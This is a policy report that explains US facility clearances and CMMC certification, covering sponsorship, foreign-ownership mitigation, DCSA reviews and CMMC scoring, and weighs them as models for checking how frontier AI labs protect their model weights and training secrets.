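# Facility clearances and CMMC certification as models for checking the security of frontier AI labs

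## What the government checks at defense contractors, and what it would check at an AI lab

Facility clearances and CMMC certification are the two main ways in which the United States government checks how defense contractors protect its information. A facility clearance is the government's determination that a company may have access to classified information. It applies to the company and not only to a building, and government inspectors keep returning for as long as the company holds it. CMMC, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, is a newer Defense Department program for information that is sensitive but unclassified. Its design leans on private assessors and on the contractors' own reports. (Since September 2025 the department has often called itself the Department of War, and its recent documents carry that name.)

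Both programs could also inform checks on frontier AI developers, or AI labs. These are the handful of companies that train the most capable general AI models, and their secrets are worth stealing. The government has spent decades checking how well private firms guard secrets, and it could use that experience at the labs. But an AI lab's secrets belong almost entirely to the lab, whereas the government owns or controls the secrets it checks on at defense contractors.

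### What contractors hold for the government

The Defense Department relies on about 200,000 private companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Much of the information these companies store for the government falls into one of three categories, and the rules that apply depend on the category.

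Classified information is information that the government has formally determined needs protection from disclosure for national security. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), defines one example, critical nuclear weapons design information, which reveals how the components of a fission or thermonuclear bomb work.

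Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to restrict. A typical example is the engineering drawing of a part for a military aircraft. The machine shop that makes the part needs no clearance to read the drawing, but it may not post it online or freely send it abroad. Before a 2010 executive order created the single category, agencies used more than 100 different markings for such information, according to the final rule that established CMMC (Department of Defense, 2024).

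Federal contract information is the broadest and least sensitive of the categories. It covers any information not meant for public release that the government provides, or that a company generates for the government, under a contract for a product or service. An unpublished delivery schedule for truck parts would count. The category excludes material on public websites and the simple transaction details a company needs to process a payment.

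### Which program covers which information

The National Industrial Security Program covers classified information held by private organizations. Its rulebook is the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), which is now a federal regulation. Five agencies hold authority under the program: the Defense Department, the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the Department of Homeland Security. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the practical work. It runs the program for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities, according to DCSA's *National Industrial Security Program Oversight*. Most of the 200,000 companies that supply the Defense Department never hold classified information.

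CMMC covers the other two categories, federal contract information and CUI. The requirements for protecting them predate CMMC. Since 2016 companies have had to meet 15 security requirements for federal contract information, and defense contractors have had to meet 110 for CUI, but the government had no regular way to check whether they did. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general found that contractors were not consistently implementing the requirements for CUI, and GAO describes CMMC as the department's response.

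CMMC does not verify the protection of classified information, though people often assume it does. A company with a perfect CMMC result may have no clearance at all. Conversely, eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the part of the NISPOM that governs security reviews, places compliance with the CUI rules "outside the scope" of the industrial security program, with a narrow exception. An agency may assess CUI during a security review if the company is in the program because it needs classified access, its classified contract also involves CUI, and the agency has told the company in advance what criteria it will use.

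The preamble to the 2024 CMMC rule lists CUI among the subjects that the NISPOM addresses, so a reader could easily conclude that facility clearances and CMMC overlap more than they do. A company that builds a classified sensor and also holds unclassified drawings for the sensor's housing has to follow two sets of rules, and a good result under one is weak evidence of how it would do under the other.

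### Who checks whom

For classified information, a government agency inspects the company, and the company inspects itself at least once a year between those inspections. CMMC has more layers because the Defense Department planned to have private firms do most of the certification work and needed a way to vouch for those firms.

| Who checks | What it is | Whom it checks |
|---|---|---|
| DCSA | Defense Department agency | Companies with facility clearances |
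| DIBCAC, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center | Government team inside the Defense Contract Management Agency | The Cyber AB's and C3PAOs' own systems; contractors with the most sensitive CUI; other contractors the department selects |
| The Cyber AB | Private accreditation body under contract to the Defense Department | C3PAOs |
| C3PAOs, or CMMC third-party assessment organizations | Private assessment firms | Contractors with CUI that hire them |
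| The contractor | Private company | Itself |

To become a C3PAO, a private firm must pass a DIBCAC assessment of its own systems, which will hold revealing details about its clients' weaknesses, and be authorized by the Cyber AB. The Cyber AB also decides appeals when a contractor disputes a result and the C3PAO cannot resolve the dispute. It works under an unpaid contract with the Defense Department. By December 2025, it had authorized 92 C3PAOs, according to GAO.

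DIBCAC is the only government body in the CMMC system that examines contractors directly. It was doing so before CMMC took effect, and by the time of the 2024 rule it had assessed 357 entities, including the largest defense contractors. The Department of Defense expected far more entities, 8,350 medium and large ones, to need a certificate from a C3PAO. Those companies do not currently need one because the department suspended that stage of the program in July 2026.

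### Why the checks run through contracts

Companies accept inspection under both programs to get government work; neither program relies on a general power to inspect private companies. A company comes under the NISPOM because it wants work that requires access to classified information. The regulation's term "classified contract" also covers licenses, grants and other agreements. The company must then take part in the government's security reviews or lose its clearance and the work that depends on it.

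CMMC is also enforced through contracts. The department states the required CMMC status when it invites bids, and a contracting officer will not award a contract to a company that lacks it, or extend an existing one. The main contractor must pass the requirement down to any subcontractor that handles the information, so it can apply to a small workshop that has never dealt with the Pentagon.

The government can set these terms because it owns or at least controls the information. That includes much of what contractors produce themselves, as well as the documents agencies give them. The stated purpose of the NISPOM, in eCFR's *§ 117.1 Purpose*, is to protect classified information that is "disclosed to, or developed by" contractors. A new classified radar technique is therefore covered even if a contractor's own engineer develops it under a defense contract. The definition of CUI likewise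 includes information that a company creates "for or on behalf of" the government.

The definition of CUI also excludes information that a private company keeps in its own systems and that did not come from the government or anyone acting for it. CMMC therefore does not cover a company's own trade secrets, however valuable, unless they become part of work for the government. This leaves AI labs mostly outside its scope.

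### What a frontier AI developer has to protect

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. A developer produces them by training the model for months on specialized chips, at great expense, and stores them as a set of files. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one or two bytes each, takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Anyone who copies the files has the model without paying for the chips, the electricity or the earlier failed experiments.

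When a customer misuses an AI service, the requests go to the developer's computers, where the developer can refuse them, keep records and close the account. A thief with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model privately and train it further, including to stop it from refusing dangerous requests, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Some companies publish their weights and so have no weights to keep secret, but developers that keep theirs closed have both commercial and security reasons to worry about theft.

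Weights are also awkward to guard. A contractor can keep a classified document in an approved vault and take it out when someone with clearance needs it. An AI lab makes money by running its weights all day on many machines, often in several data centers, to answer requests from the public. Its researchers also need access to the weights to test the model and build the next one.

A lab's secret training methods include the choice and preparation of data, the code, the settings that kept a large training run from failing, and the knowledge of which promising ideas didn't work. Some of this is in files, but employees have much of it in their heads and can take it to a rival without copying anything. Stolen methods could help a competitor build several models, while stolen weights give it only one, which will become outdated.

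The lab's internal systems also need protection, from tampering as well as from spying. These include the computing clusters, code repositories, staff accounts and research tools through which an intruder would reach everything else. Someone who altered the training data or the code might change how a model behaves, and the developer might release the model without noticing the change.

A useful inspection of an AI lab would have to establish how many complete copies of the weights exist, whose machines they are on, and whether one employee can export them without a second person's approval. It would also have to establish whether anybody would notice a terabyte leaving the network slowly over several weeks, how the company vets the people who run its clusters, and whether it could tell afterwards what an intruder had read.

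Neither defense program currently requires an AI lab to answer those questions about its commercial models. The lab created the weights with its own money, on systems it owns or rents, for its own business, so they are not federal contract information or CUI. They are also not classified, because the executive order on classification covers only information that the government owns, controls, or has had produced for it. Labs that sell to the Defense Department do hold some government information, such as contract documents, military data, or a version of a model adapted for a classified task, and the existing rules apply to that. But CMMC covers the systems that process, store or transmit the government's information. A lab that keeps its defense work on a separate network could meet every requirement there without an assessor looking at the cluster that holds its most valuable model. A thief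 would target an ordinary commercial data center if it held the same weights as a guarded government network.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well a lab protects its assets. Customers see a model's answers but not the access controls behind them. The lab can describe its security publicly only in general terms, because details would help attackers, and readers can't independently check even that description. A lack of reported thefts is poor evidence of security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the lab may not notice. The Defense Department could check more than the public could, since many of its contracts gave it rights of access, but for years it relied largely on contractors' own statements that they met the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Its inspector general had to visit contractors to find out how often they did not.

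### Who should do the checking

There are three positions on how to close that gap, and each has a working or recently working example in the defense world.

One option is for the government to inspect AI labs as the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects defense contractors. DCSA officials visit a company to examine its security, and they can take away its access to classified information if it falls short. In fiscal year 2024, the agency carried out about 4,670 security reviews across roughly 13,000 cleared facilities, or about one for every three facilities (DCSA, 2025). Government inspectors don't depend on the company for their fees, and they can use secret intelligence about who is trying to break in. It is unclear whether a government could hire enough inspectors who understand frontier AI labs.

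The government could write the standard and leave the visits to accredited private firms paid by the companies they assess, as it does with the C3PAOs. The Cyber AB, which has an obvious stake in the matter, defended this "private-sector, market-based, industry-led approach" as the opposite of bureaucracy in its response to the Defense Department's 2026 request for comments. A market can add assessors faster than a civil service can, but that helps only if the assessors are willing to fail the companies that pay them.

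The third position is self-assessment with selective government checks. Companies grade themselves and a senior company official affirms the result, while government assessors examine some of them. The Department of War now uses this approach for CUI. Its *About CMMC* describes enforcement through "self-assessments and select government-led assessments" while a task force reviews the program. This approach costs companies the least and keeps small firms from leaving defense work over the price of an audit. It also depends the most on companies grading themselves honestly and competently, and on a real chance that the government will check.

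## The case for government inspection: how a facility clearance works

The government has long inspected defense contractors. In 1993, an executive order created the National Industrial Security Program to replace the separate programs that various agencies had run. An inspector's power over a company comes largely from the conditions the company accepted to get its clearance. Before it could see any classified documents, it had to tell the government who owned it, submit its top managers to background investigations and agree to let inspectors in.

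### Getting the clearance

Suppose a large defense contractor wants a 40-person software company to write code for a Secret radar. The software company cannot apply for a clearance itself. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, the section of the NISPOM on clearing companies in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if the company needs classified information to prepare its bid. The company may not advertise its clearance, except to recruit for jobs that require one. DCSA can end the clearance when the company no longer needs access.

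A facility clearance is therefore not a general certificate of good security. An AI lab could not request one to reassure investors or the public that it protects its model weights.

DCSA then considers whether the company is eligible. The company must be organized under US law, be located in the United States and have a record of lawful business dealings. It also needs enough cleared employees to run a security program. DCSA can still refuse a company that meets these requirements if it judges the company to be an unacceptable risk to national security.

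Once DCSA accepts the sponsorship, it emails the company. From the date of that email, the company has 20 days to submit its governance documents and forms, and 45 days to request background investigations of its managers and send in their fingerprints, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article from the recruitment site ClearedJobs. For the rest of the process, DCSA says it is "unable to provide a timeline due to many variables." It can grant an interim clearance while the investigations continue, but is not required to.

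The paperwork includes a security agreement with the Defense Department, DD Form 441, in which the company agrees to follow the NISPOM. The company must also complete a questionnaire about foreign interests, Standard Form 328, which DCSA uses to decide whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* applies this label when a foreign government, business or person has enough power over a company to steer its decisions, and could use that power in a way that exposes classified information or harms classified work. That power need not come from owning shares, since a large foreign loan or dependence on one foreign customer could give similar influence.

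The company's senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must each hold a personal clearance at the same level as the facility. DCSA also looks at anyone else who holds a majority stake or can influence how the company is run. It can require those people to get clearances or let the board formally exclude them. To exclude someone, the board resolves that the person will have no access to classified information and is not in a position to affect classified work.

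The security officer runs the company's security program day to day. The insider-threat official collects warning signs about employees from sources such as personnel files and network logs. A company that will process classified information on its own computers also needs a systems security manager. The senior manager appoints the first two officials but cannot delegate accountability for the facility.

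One employee may hold several of these posts, so in a very small company the structure can exist mostly on paper. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports a DCSA employee's account of a five-person company that described its insider-threat program as "we look at each other and that's it." Participants in six of GAO's 12 focus groups with DCSA regional staff said that companies often ran these programs badly.

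The software company now has its clearance, but it needs a separate approval of its vaults, locks and alarms before it may keep classified documents in its office. Many companies never seek this approval because their staff see classified material only at government sites or other contractors' premises. DCSA officials say this is true of about 8,000 of the more than 12,500 facilities in the program. An AI lab under a similar regime would resemble the minority that need this approval, since its most valuable secrets would be on machines it runs or rents.

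### What a foreign owner gives up

A foreign-owned company can do classified work if it negotiates an arrangement with DCSA that keeps the owner away from classified information. Owners with more power over the company have to give up more. A new applicant under FOCI cannot see classified information until an arrangement is in place. The law firm Holland & Knight (2022), citing DCSA, reported that more than 600 facilities had such arrangements. It also said the agency was moving from standard templates toward terms written for each company.

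If the problem is not ownership, DCSA may ask the company to end a foreign loan, find other sources of income or physically separate the part of the business that does classified work. Ownership problems have five main remedies.

A board resolution may be enough when the foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock. The board names the shareholder, records the number and type of shares, and certifies, at the outset and every year after, that the shareholder will not have access to classified information.

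If a Danish corporation owned 25 percent of a company's stock and had the right to a board seat, the company would need a security control agreement. The Danish owner could keep its director, but the board would also need at least one outside director, a US citizen with a security clearance and no previous involvement with the company or its foreign owner.

If the foreign owner effectively controls the company, DCSA may use a special security agreement. The owner still has a say in running the business through its own directors, but the outside directors must outnumber them, according to 2023 slides from NDIA, a defense industry association. To receive Top Secret material or categories such as cryptographic secrets and nuclear weapons data, the company may also need a finding that giving it the information is consistent with national security. The agency that controls a category may have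 to agree as well.

A foreign owner can avoid that restriction by giving up control. Under a proxy agreement, it transfers its voting rights to three cleared US citizens who have government approval and no previous ties to the owner. They run the company as its owners would, and need the foreign owner's consent only for a few decisions, such as selling a substantial part of the company's assets, merging it with another company or filing for bankruptcy. A voting trust is almost the same, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares. In both cases the owner keeps only a financial interest, and the company must be able to survive financially without the owner.

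| Remedy | When DCSA may use it | What the foreign owner gives up | Limits on the company's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Owner cannot elect a director | Any access to classified information | None |
| Security control agreement | Owner has a right to a board seat but not control | The above, and it must accept at least one outside director | None |
| Special security agreement | Owner effectively controls the company | The above, and its majority on the board | May need a special finding for the most sensitive information |
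| Proxy agreement | Owner effectively controls the company | Its voting rights, except on a few major decisions | None |
| Voting trust | Owner effectively controls the company | Its voting rights, with the same exceptions, and legal title to its shares | None |

A company with any of these arrangements except a board resolution must also set up a government security committee of cleared directors. The company's security officer works under the committee's authority. The company needs a plan to keep its networks separate from its owner's, and it generally cannot share an address with the owner. DCSA meets the committee at least once a year to review any breaches. Special security agreements, proxy agreements and voting trusts expire after five years.

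A cleared company has to tell DCSA when it enters negotiations that could reasonably lead to foreign control. An AI lab with investors from several countries and many foreign researchers would strain these arrangements more than a typical radar maker does.

### Authorizing a classified computer system

A company with a facility clearance still needs a separate authorization for each computer system before putting classified information on it. DCSA is responsible for about 6,000 of these systems, according to its *NISP Cybersecurity Office (NCSO)*. The authorization process follows a seven-step framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets many federal computer security standards.

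The company categorizes the system by how much harm would follow if someone read the information, altered it or made it unavailable. Unless the contract sets other levels, the starting point is moderate for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. The company then selects security controls to match, installs them and describes them in a system security plan. It tests whether they work and certifies the result to DCSA.

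A DCSA cybersecurity specialist reviews this package. An authorizing official at the agency then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company may not use the system for classified work until that official authorizes it. The seventh step, monitoring, lasts as long as the system does. The company has to monitor what users do on the system and inspect the system at least every 12 months. Some changes to the system require a new authorization. If the system connects to the Defense Department's own classified network, DCSA also sends inspection teams that US Cyber Command has certified.

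The government makes its decision before the information arrives. This order would be valuable at an AI lab, because inspectors could examine a new computing cluster before the lab copied its best model there. The default risk levels would suit a lab less well. They put confidentiality first, but labs also have to guard against tampering, so a regime for labs would need to set the integrity level higher.

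### Self-inspections and mandatory reports

The company's annual self-inspection covers its classified work, its computer systems and its insider-threat program. The company writes a report and keeps it until after DCSA's next review. The senior manager certifies to DCSA in writing that the inspection took place, that the other key managers know the results and that the company has fixed the problems it found.

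The quality of these self-inspections varies. In six of GAO's focus groups, DCSA staff said a poor self-inspection usually meant they would find security problems at the company. Several used the phrase "pencil whipped," meaning someone had filled in the form without doing the work. DCSA can at least compare a company's report with what DCSA staff find on a visit.

The company also has to report events as they happen. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires a prompt written report to the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage or sabotage, with a copy to DCSA. Reports to DCSA cover a much wider range of matters, including:

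- information that casts doubt on a cleared employee's reliability, though not mere rumor
- attempts by outsiders to get classified information out of employees
- changes of ownership or of key managers
- emergencies that leave the company unable to protect classified material
- doubts about whether a subcontractor, or the main contractor above it, can protect classified information

If classified information may have leaked, the company must start an inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms an actual or suspected loss, the company must report it promptly, then submit a final report that names the people responsible and explains what it has done to prevent a repeat. After a cyber incident on a classified system, the company must also describe the attacker's method and hand over a sample of any malicious software it has isolated. Defense Department staff can demand access to the company's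 equipment to work out what the attacker took from the department's programs.

DCSA had 815 cases of security violations open at some point in fiscal year 2025, most of them reported by contractors. The usual problem was a "data spill," in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system, for instance when someone pastes it into an ordinary email. Companies do, then, report at least some of their own failures, but we can't tell from this figure how many they keep quiet about or never notice.

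A reporting duty like this would be useful at AI labs even without regular inspections. If a stranger offered a lab's engineer money for details of a training run, the lab might treat the offer as a personnel matter. When a stranger approaches a cleared employee in a similar way, the contractor has to report it, and the government can then check whether the same person has contacted anyone else.

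### The security review

DCSA's security reviews separate this model from a self-assessment program. DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process* describes them as one of the agency's main ways of learning how a company's security works in practice. DCSA usually gives notice, but it can arrive unannounced. Its staff can examine any area or container under the company's control and interview employees in private during working hours. These interviews may reveal that nobody follows a rule that looks fine in the company's manual.

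Industrial security representatives and information system security professionals conduct most of the inspections. The representatives look at the company's security program as a whole, and the information system specialists examine its classified computers. One representative can review a small facility with no classified material in a day, while a large facility takes longer and needs a bigger team. Defense Department guidance calls for a review every 12 months at facilities that may hold classified material or have a FOCI arrangement, and every 18 months elsewhere. DCSA can adjust those intervals according to risk, but in practice it reviews facilities much less often than the guidance calls for because it lacks staff.

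In fiscal year 2025 the agency completed 4,634 reviews, some of them remotely. It had 479 people working on industrial security, 329 of them in the field. It spent about $163 million on this work, including the development of new software, or roughly $13,000 per cleared facility.

At the end of a review, DCSA rates the company superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory. Since October 2024 it has also given a numeric score. DCSA first checks whether the company is in "general conformity" with the rules. *Intro to the Security Rating Score*, a set of DCSA slides for contractors, defines this as having no critical vulnerability, no serious vulnerability found throughout the company's security program, and no other serious security issue.

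According to the slides, a company that stores no classified material can have no isolated serious vulnerabilities, while a company in the next tier up can have one. The slides show scores of 90, 70 and 50 alongside the ratings satisfactory, marginal and unsatisfactory. Reviewers also judge the company against written criteria, with examples of how a contractor might meet each one. The examples are not exhaustive, and reviewers are supposed to consider the intent of a criterion as well as its wording.

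Many of the vulnerabilities DCSA finds are not technical. Of the 1,032 open in September 2025, 231 concerned procedures, 204 concerned training and briefings, and 111 concerned information system security. These counts cover only problems that companies had not yet fixed, so they understate any type that companies fix quickly. They still suggest that much of the program's everyday work is managing people and keeping records. That work helps protect against careless or disloyal employees, but it is weaker evidence of how the company would fare against a skilled hacker.

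### What happens after a bad rating

A company rated satisfactory or better still has to deal with any problems DCSA found. The company and DCSA follow up in writing within 15 days on vulnerabilities and within 30 days on administrative findings. DCSA is supposed to complete a formal compliance review within 120 days of a marginal rating and within 30 days of an unsatisfactory one.

If the company cannot protect classified information adequately, DCSA can temporarily invalidate its clearance, which gives the company a chance to correct its problems. In the meantime, it cannot win new classified contracts, and it can continue existing classified work only if the agency that awarded the contract agrees. For a subcontractor such as the software company, DCSA also informs the main contractor, which may start looking for a replacement.

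DCSA revokes a clearance only as a last resort, when a company is unable or unwilling to protect classified information. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as the government instructs. A firm that depends on classified contracts may not survive this, so revocation is a strong threat. The intermediate step lets DCSA pressure a company without putting it out of business.

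### Why this model might suit AI labs

One advantage of using government inspectors at AI labs is their knowledge of foreign spying. DCSA employs counterintelligence agents and receives reports of suspicious contacts from companies across the defense industry. In 2023 it identified and reviewed thousands of incidents that probably involved foreign attempts to get classified information and technology from industry. Software was among the three categories of technology that foreign collectors targeted most. Because DCSA receives reports from many companies, it can recognize when strange job applications at several of them belong to one campaign. A private assessor sees only its own clients and usually has no access to secret intelligence.

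Inspectors can also share such intelligence with the company, because the managers they deal with hold clearances. Under the NISPOM, a company's senior manager is supposed to base security decisions on classified threat reporting. If the government learned that a foreign intelligence service had recruited someone in a lab's data center team, it would need someone at the lab whom it could lawfully tell and who had the authority to act the same day.

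An inspector's independence matters as much as their knowledge. A DCSA inspector doesn't lose a client by reporting bad news. Companies do have some influence over the system, since they worked with DCSA on the numeric score, which DCSA presented as "a direct response to industry feedback" about its ratings. But helping to design the score gives a company much less leverage over its own result than paying its inspector would.

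The facility clearance system also covers ways that secrets can leak without hacking. A researcher might take knowledge of a lab's training methods to a foreign rival, or an investor with a board seat might ask for technical details in an ordinary meeting. Background investigations, insider-threat programs and FOCI arrangements are meant to address these risks, which a test of the lab's network could miss.

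Some evidence suggests that regular visits make a difference. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year that a review is late. DCSA was asking for more inspectors at the time, so it had an interest in that figure. However, its field staff also said in eight of the 12 focus groups that visits were critical for finding problems, and one employee recalled discovering a great many missed software patches and updates when on-site inspections resumed after the pandemic. This evidence shows that inspectors find more broken rules when they visit, but it is harder to establish whether the visits also prevent thefts.

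The power to stop work would be the hardest part of the clearance system to apply to AI labs. DCSA's sanctions work because the company needs classified information and the government can take it back. An AI lab that lost its clearance would lose some contracts, but its commercial models would keep running on the same machines. To have comparable power, an inspector would need legal authority to order a lab to remove its weights from an insecure cluster, or to keep them off a new one until the lab had fixed a problem. The inspector could then act before a theft, which is much more useful than punishing the lab afterwards.

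### Would it be too slow?

AI labs change much faster than most defense contractors. A lab may add data centers, bring in new investors and replace its best model within a year. The defense clearance process may be too slow to keep up with these changes. DCSA will not estimate how long a clearance takes. Industry representatives told GAO that DCSA can take a year to approve a reported change, such as a change in ownership, and that a company can submit only one change at a time.

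Some of this delay comes from DCSA's own systems and workload rather than from government inspection itself. Its main database often breaks down, requires people to enter the same information twice and has no back button. The agency expects to finish replacing it in fiscal year 2028. DCSA also has to spread its staff over thousands of companies, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. Assigning eight inspectors full time to each of five labs would take 40 people, about a twelfth of DCSA's current industrial security staff. Finding 40 people with the right skills would be harder than funding their positions.

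The rules also let companies keep working during many of the delays. A cleared company that comes under foreign influence can usually keep its clearance while it negotiates a remedy in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. Some oversight also takes place between formal reviews. One DCSA employee told GAO that they had monthly contact with the larger and more complex companies, and another said that most visits to industry were for advice and other checks. Inspectors who already know a lab's systems and staff could judge a change much faster than a team that arrives once a year and starts from scratch.

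The objection is strongest against approvals that must come before work can start, such as the authorization of a computer system. A lab that had to wait months for approval to use a new cluster would lose a great deal of money and perhaps its lead over competitors. A regime for AI labs could require prior approval only for a few major events, such as moving a complete copy of the weights to a new site or giving a foreign investor a board seat. Inspectors would check everything else while the lab kept working. They would therefore find some weaknesses only after the weights had been exposed, and they could not recover any weights stolen in the meantime.

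## The case for accredited private assessors: how CMMC certification works

DCSA cannot visit every cleared company as often as its guidance calls for, and far more companies handle sensitive unclassified information than hold clearances. The Defense Department therefore planned to have private firms do most CMMC certification. The program's regulation, eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), describes CMMC as "a viable means of conducting the volume of assessments necessary" to check contractors.

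The system was already running when the department suspended mandatory certification in July 2026. About 2,000 contractors had obtained certificates since early 2025, according to the Cyber AB's August 2026 comments.

### The three levels

CMMC has three levels, and each adds requirements to the one below. The Defense Department officials responsible for a purchase choose the level based on what information the contractor will handle and how much harm losing that information would do.

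Level 1 is for companies that hold only federal contract information. Its 15 requirements are basic measures, such as limiting system access to authorized users, escorting visitors and keeping antivirus software up to date. Companies assess themselves every year and must meet all 15.

Level 2 is for companies that hold CUI. Its 110 requirements come unchanged from the second revision of NIST SP 800-171, the federal standard for protecting CUI on systems outside the government. Some contracts allow the company to assess itself against these requirements, while others require a certificate from a C3PAO based on the same requirements.

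Level 3 is for the department's most critical programs and technologies. It adds 24 requirements meant to protect against skilled, well-funded and persistent attackers, such as foreign intelligence services. The company needs a security operations center that runs around the clock and a response team that can deploy within 24 hours. It must also search its network for intruders who have slipped past its defenses, and have testers try to break in at least once a year.

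| Level | Requirements | Who assesses | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | The company | Every year |
| 2, self-assessed | 110 | The company | Every three years |
| 2, certified | The same 110 | A C3PAO | Every three years |
| 3 | The 110 plus 24 more | A C3PAO for the 110, then DIBCAC for the 24 | Every three years |

A company needs a perfect Level 2 result from a C3PAO before it can be assessed for Level 3. DIBCAC, the government's own assessment team, may recheck any part of that result, and it can pause or end the Level 3 assessment if it finds that the company does not meet one of the 110 Level 2 requirements.

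At every level, a senior company official must also file a statement, called an affirmation, after each assessment and again every year, saying that the company has implemented the requirements and will keep doing so. A Level 2 company may go three years between assessments, and the government relies on the affirmations during that time. They also make a particular executive answerable for the company's security. A knowingly false affirmation could expose the company to a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that defraud it.

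### Setting the boundary

A Level 2 assessment usually covers only part of a company's network. Before the assessment begins, the company has to define which people, machines and facilities are in scope, based mainly on where CUI can go.

Suppose a machine shop makes brackets for a military aircraft from drawings that are CUI. The computers its engineers use to open the drawings are inside the boundary, and the assessor checks them against all 110 requirements. The firewall protecting those computers is also inside, but the assessor checks it only against the requirements relevant to what it does.

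Some equipment inside the boundary gets a lighter check. The sales team's laptops might share a network with the drawings even though company policy forbids storing drawings on them. The assessor reads the company's documentation of how it manages these laptops and looks further only if something raises doubts. Any extra checks must not add materially to the length or cost of the assessment. A computer-controlled milling machine may be impossible to secure fully. The shop has to document how it manages the risk, but the assessor does not test the machine against the rest of the 110 requirements.

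The payroll computers are outside the boundary if they are on a separate network that the drawings cannot reach. The shop has to be ready to justify leaving them out.

The requirements can also cover the shop's suppliers. If the shop stores the drawings with a cloud provider, the service must meet the "Moderate" security baseline of FedRAMP (the government's program for authorizing cloud services) or an equivalent. If another kind of IT contractor handles the drawings, the assessor examines that contractor's services as part of the shop's assessment.

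These rules encourage companies to keep CUI in as small a part of their systems as possible. The Cyber AB, which has to meet the same 110 requirements, set up a separate cloud environment for CUI. A small environment is cheaper to assess and can be safer, since fewer people and machines touch the information. But a customer then learns very little from the certificate about the rest of the company's network.

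### Collecting the evidence

An assessment starts from the company's system security plan, which describes the systems inside the boundary and how the company meets each requirement. An assessor cannot complete the assessment without an up-to-date plan.

A C3PAO sends a team of at least two certified assessors to compare the plan with what the company actually does. They use a companion NIST guide that divides the 110 requirements into 320 narrower objectives. Under the guide, they can gather evidence by examining documents and records, interviewing staff, or testing.

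For example, one requirement is to protect systems when an employee leaves. An assessor could read the machine shop's policy, ask the office manager what happened after the last resignation, and ask an administrator to show whether the former employee's account still works. The test could reveal an active account even if the policy is excellent and the office manager is sincere.

Companies may not submit drafts or working papers as evidence. They must keep the final evidence for six years and give the C3PAO a "hash" of each file. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The C3PAO uploads the hashes to a Defense Department database. If the department later investigates, it can tell whether the company has altered its evidence, even though the files never left the company.

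The assessors then mark each requirement as met, not met or not applicable. A requirement is met only if the company satisfies every objective under it, and "not applicable" counts the same as "met." If the company disputes a finding, it can submit more evidence until 10 business days after the active assessment ends, unless the C3PAO has already delivered its final report.

A company with a perfect score may still have some known weaknesses, because two exceptions let a requirement count as "met" when it is not fully satisfied. The first covers requirements that the company cannot feasibly apply to certain equipment, such as a replica of an older system that the military still uses. The second covers temporary problems that arise after the company has put a measure in place, for instance when a software update breaks something. The company has to document a temporary problem and show progress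 on fixing it, but the rule sets no standard deadline.

### How the score works

A company starts with 110 points and loses points for each requirement it does not meet. eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* sorts the requirements by how much harm a gap could do:

- 42 requirements cost 5 points each, because a gap could let an attacker exploit the network significantly or steal CUI.
- 14 requirements cost 3 points each, because a gap would have a specific and confined effect.
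- 51 requirements cost 1 point each, because a gap would have a limited or indirect effect.

The other three requirements have special rules. Multifactor authentication requires users to log in with something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. A company loses 5 points if nobody uses it and 3 if only remote users and administrators do. For encryption of CUI, a company loses 5 points if it doesn't encrypt the information and 3 if it uses a product without the government's FIPS validation. The system security plan has no point value because a company can't be scored without one.

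The deductions add up to much more than 110, so a company that had a security plan but met none of the other requirements would score minus 203.

A company that meets all 110 requirements gets "final" status. A company with some gaps may get "conditional" status, which lets it win contracts while it fixes them, but only if:

- its score is at least 80 percent of the maximum, which is 88 points
- every unmet requirement is worth 1 point, except that the company may be using encryption without FIPS validation
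- it meets six requirements that the rule never allows companies to put off

Those six require a contractor to have a security plan, control connections to outside systems, keep CUI off public websites, escort visitors, log who enters the premises, and manage keys and other means of physical access.

The company then has 180 days to close the gaps. If a C3PAO did the original assessment, a C3PAO must also confirm the fixes, but it checks only the requirements the company failed. If the company misses the deadline, its conditional status expires. It cannot win more contracts that require that status until it earns a new one, and the department can use the ordinary remedies for breach on the company's existing contracts.

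Level 3 scoring is simpler. Each of the 24 additional requirements is worth 1 point, and a company needs at least 20 points for conditional status. It can put off the annual penetration test, but not seven other requirements, which include the security operations center and the response team.

### Two hypothetical companies

Hypothetical company A makes parts for military drones. It loses 3 points because it encrypts its CUI with a product that lacks FIPS validation. It also fails 19 of the 1-point requirements. For example, it has never tested its plan for responding to a cyberattack, and it doesn't train staff to recognize signs that a colleague may be a threat. None of the requirements it fails is among the six that a company may not put off meeting.

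Hypothetical company B makes navigation software and meets 109 of the 110 requirements. Its administrators and remote workers use multifactor authentication, but ordinary employees in the office log in to the network with only a password.

| | Hypothetical company A | Hypothetical company B |
|---|---|---|
| Unmet requirements | 20 | 1 |
| Calculation | 110 − 19 − 3 | 110 − 3 |
| Score | 88 | 107 |
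| Can it put off every gap? | Yes | No |
| Result | Conditional status | No status |

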